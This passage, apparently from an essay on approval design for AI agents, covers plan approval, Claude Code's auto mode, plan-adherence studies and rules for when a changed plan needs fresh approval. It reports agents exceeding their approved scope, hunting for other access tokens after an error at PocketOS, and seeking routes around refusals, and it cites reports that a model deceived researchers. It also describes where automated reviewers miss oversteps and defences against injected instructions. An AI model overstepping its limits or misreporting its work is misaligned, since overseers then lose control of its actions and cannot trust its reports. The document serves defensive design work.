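A person could instead approve the whole plan at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They seem to read plans more closely, although many rejections may come from wanting a different approach rather than spotting a hazard. Plans also give the reader more information than most approval prompts do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. But a step like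 "delete the originals" leaves out the server, the account and the list of records, so a plan needs to include these details for its approval to be meaningful.

### Letting a model approve

Auto mode removes most of the questions the user would otherwise have to answer. Anthropic's earlier post reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

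In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar benchmark result, in which automated systems missed some oversteps when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

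Auto mode should block an agent from searching files for other access tokens after it meets an authentication error, which is very close to what happened at PocketOS. In the original design, however, the reviewing model received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file or web page could not influence the decision. The reviewing model might therefore have lacked information about what a storage volume contained. Anthropic has since given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

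Automatic approval can also be hard to see. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. They argue that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or adjust.

A reviewing model could instead learn from the user's own past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted what data 205 people would let an agent share. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when the model was confident. But people often granted too much access or too little, so a model that copied their decisions perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

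### Agents that leave the plan

Approving a plan is useful only if the agent then follows it, and agents that decide each step as they go may never produce a plan to approve. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents keep to their plans, but two of its three sets of runs contained no explicit plan. It scores the quality of a plan separately from adherence to it, because an agent can faithfully follow a bad plan.

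*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of adherence, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan. Without a plan, the agent fell back on routines from its training, which were often incomplete. A standard plan helped it fix more software problems, and reminding it of the plan at intervals reduced violations, though a reminder is only an instruction, like those that failed at PocketOS. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none, so an approver who edits a plan without understanding the work could leave the agent worse off than if it had improvised.

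Measures of adherence can miss unapproved actions, which matter most to an approver. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores agents on whether they completed the steps they declared. Extra actions don't lower the score unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion, and if the agent revises its plan, the score uses the new one. This makes sense for judging whether an agent finishes what it starts, but an agent that completed all six steps of the database plan and also deleted the backups could get full marks. A permit also needs a count of the actions that nobody approved.

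An agent can take those extra actions without breaking any access rule. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that agents did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

The problem has already affected the release of a leading model. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected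 the model to be much better at working without human help.

These reports give no rates, so we can't tell from them how often the model overstepped. The two failures are particularly bad together, because an agent that exceeds its permit and then misreports its work would defeat any hand-back that relies on the agent's own account. The deletion permit avoids this by taking its evidence from the database's log.

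### Fixing the plan first

A stricter approach prevents the agent from changing the plan at all. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system that does this, mainly to protect agents from hidden instructions in emails and web pages. A language model writes the complete plan once, in a small formal language, before any tool runs. Ordinary code checks the plan, and another program executes it exactly as written. Tool results never go back to the model that wrote the plan, so nothing in them can alter it.

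Such a plan can still contain conditions and loops. For example, the database plan could include "if the check passes, delete the originals; otherwise, stop". But if something happened that the model had not planned for, such as the archive being full, the task would end. At PocketOS, the agent would have stopped at the credential mismatch and left a developer with a small problem to fix.

SPA also tracks where each piece of data comes from and rejects plans in which untrusted data would drive an important action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, these checks reduced the success rate of one type of attack to zero. They also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 53% to 29%. Many ordinary tasks depend on outside data, such as paying an invoice into the account it names. The 53% already includes any loss from holding the agent to its plan, so the comparison doesn't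 measure that loss.

Zhou and Zhang suggest a compromise in which the agent first gets permission only to explore. For the database, it could list the tables and select the old records with a read-only account, then write the rest of its plan. The approver would see 18,400 actual records and could examine a sample before letting the agent copy or delete anything. This takes two approvals instead of one, but the second covers a plan based on what the server contains.

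### When a change needs fresh approval

Most plans will need some changes, and asking the user to approve each one would again produce too many prompts. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between making a choice within an existing permission and extending that permission. If a user lets an agent send a report to "our contact at the partner company", the agent can look up the name in a trusted directory. If a document it reads contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else as well, following it would extend the permission, which the document cannot authorize.

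They express the basic test with sets. Let *G* be everything the agent currently has permission to do and *A*(π) be everything that plan π requires. The agent may switch to a new plan π′ without asking if:

*A*(π′) ⊆ *G*

If *G* is only a list of permitted actions, this test misses changes of order. Deleting the records before checking the copy requires exactly the same actions as deleting them afterwards. The approval therefore also has to include conditions on sequence, such as the rule that no deletion may start until the check has passed. With both tests, changes to the database plan might work out like this:

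| Change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in batches of 50 instead of 100 | No | The records and the destination are the same |
| Retry a batch that failed to copy | No | It is the same action, provided the retry can't create duplicates |
| Use a different archive because the first is full | Yes | Other people may be able to read it, and other programs may erase it |
| Add 700 records that the first selection missed | Yes | The approver signed a list without them |
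| Delete while the check is still running | Refuse | It breaks a condition of the approval |
| Use another access token after an error | Yes | The new token may allow more than the approver intended |

Code outside the agent should apply these tests, as in SafeGate's runtime checks, because an agent trying to finish a job is a poor judge of whether its new idea is permitted.

The agent's response to a refusal also needs a rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. In auto mode, Claude Code receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. This count can catch an agent that keeps trying to get past a block. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent needed only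 one command, so the rule about new access tokens would have mattered more.
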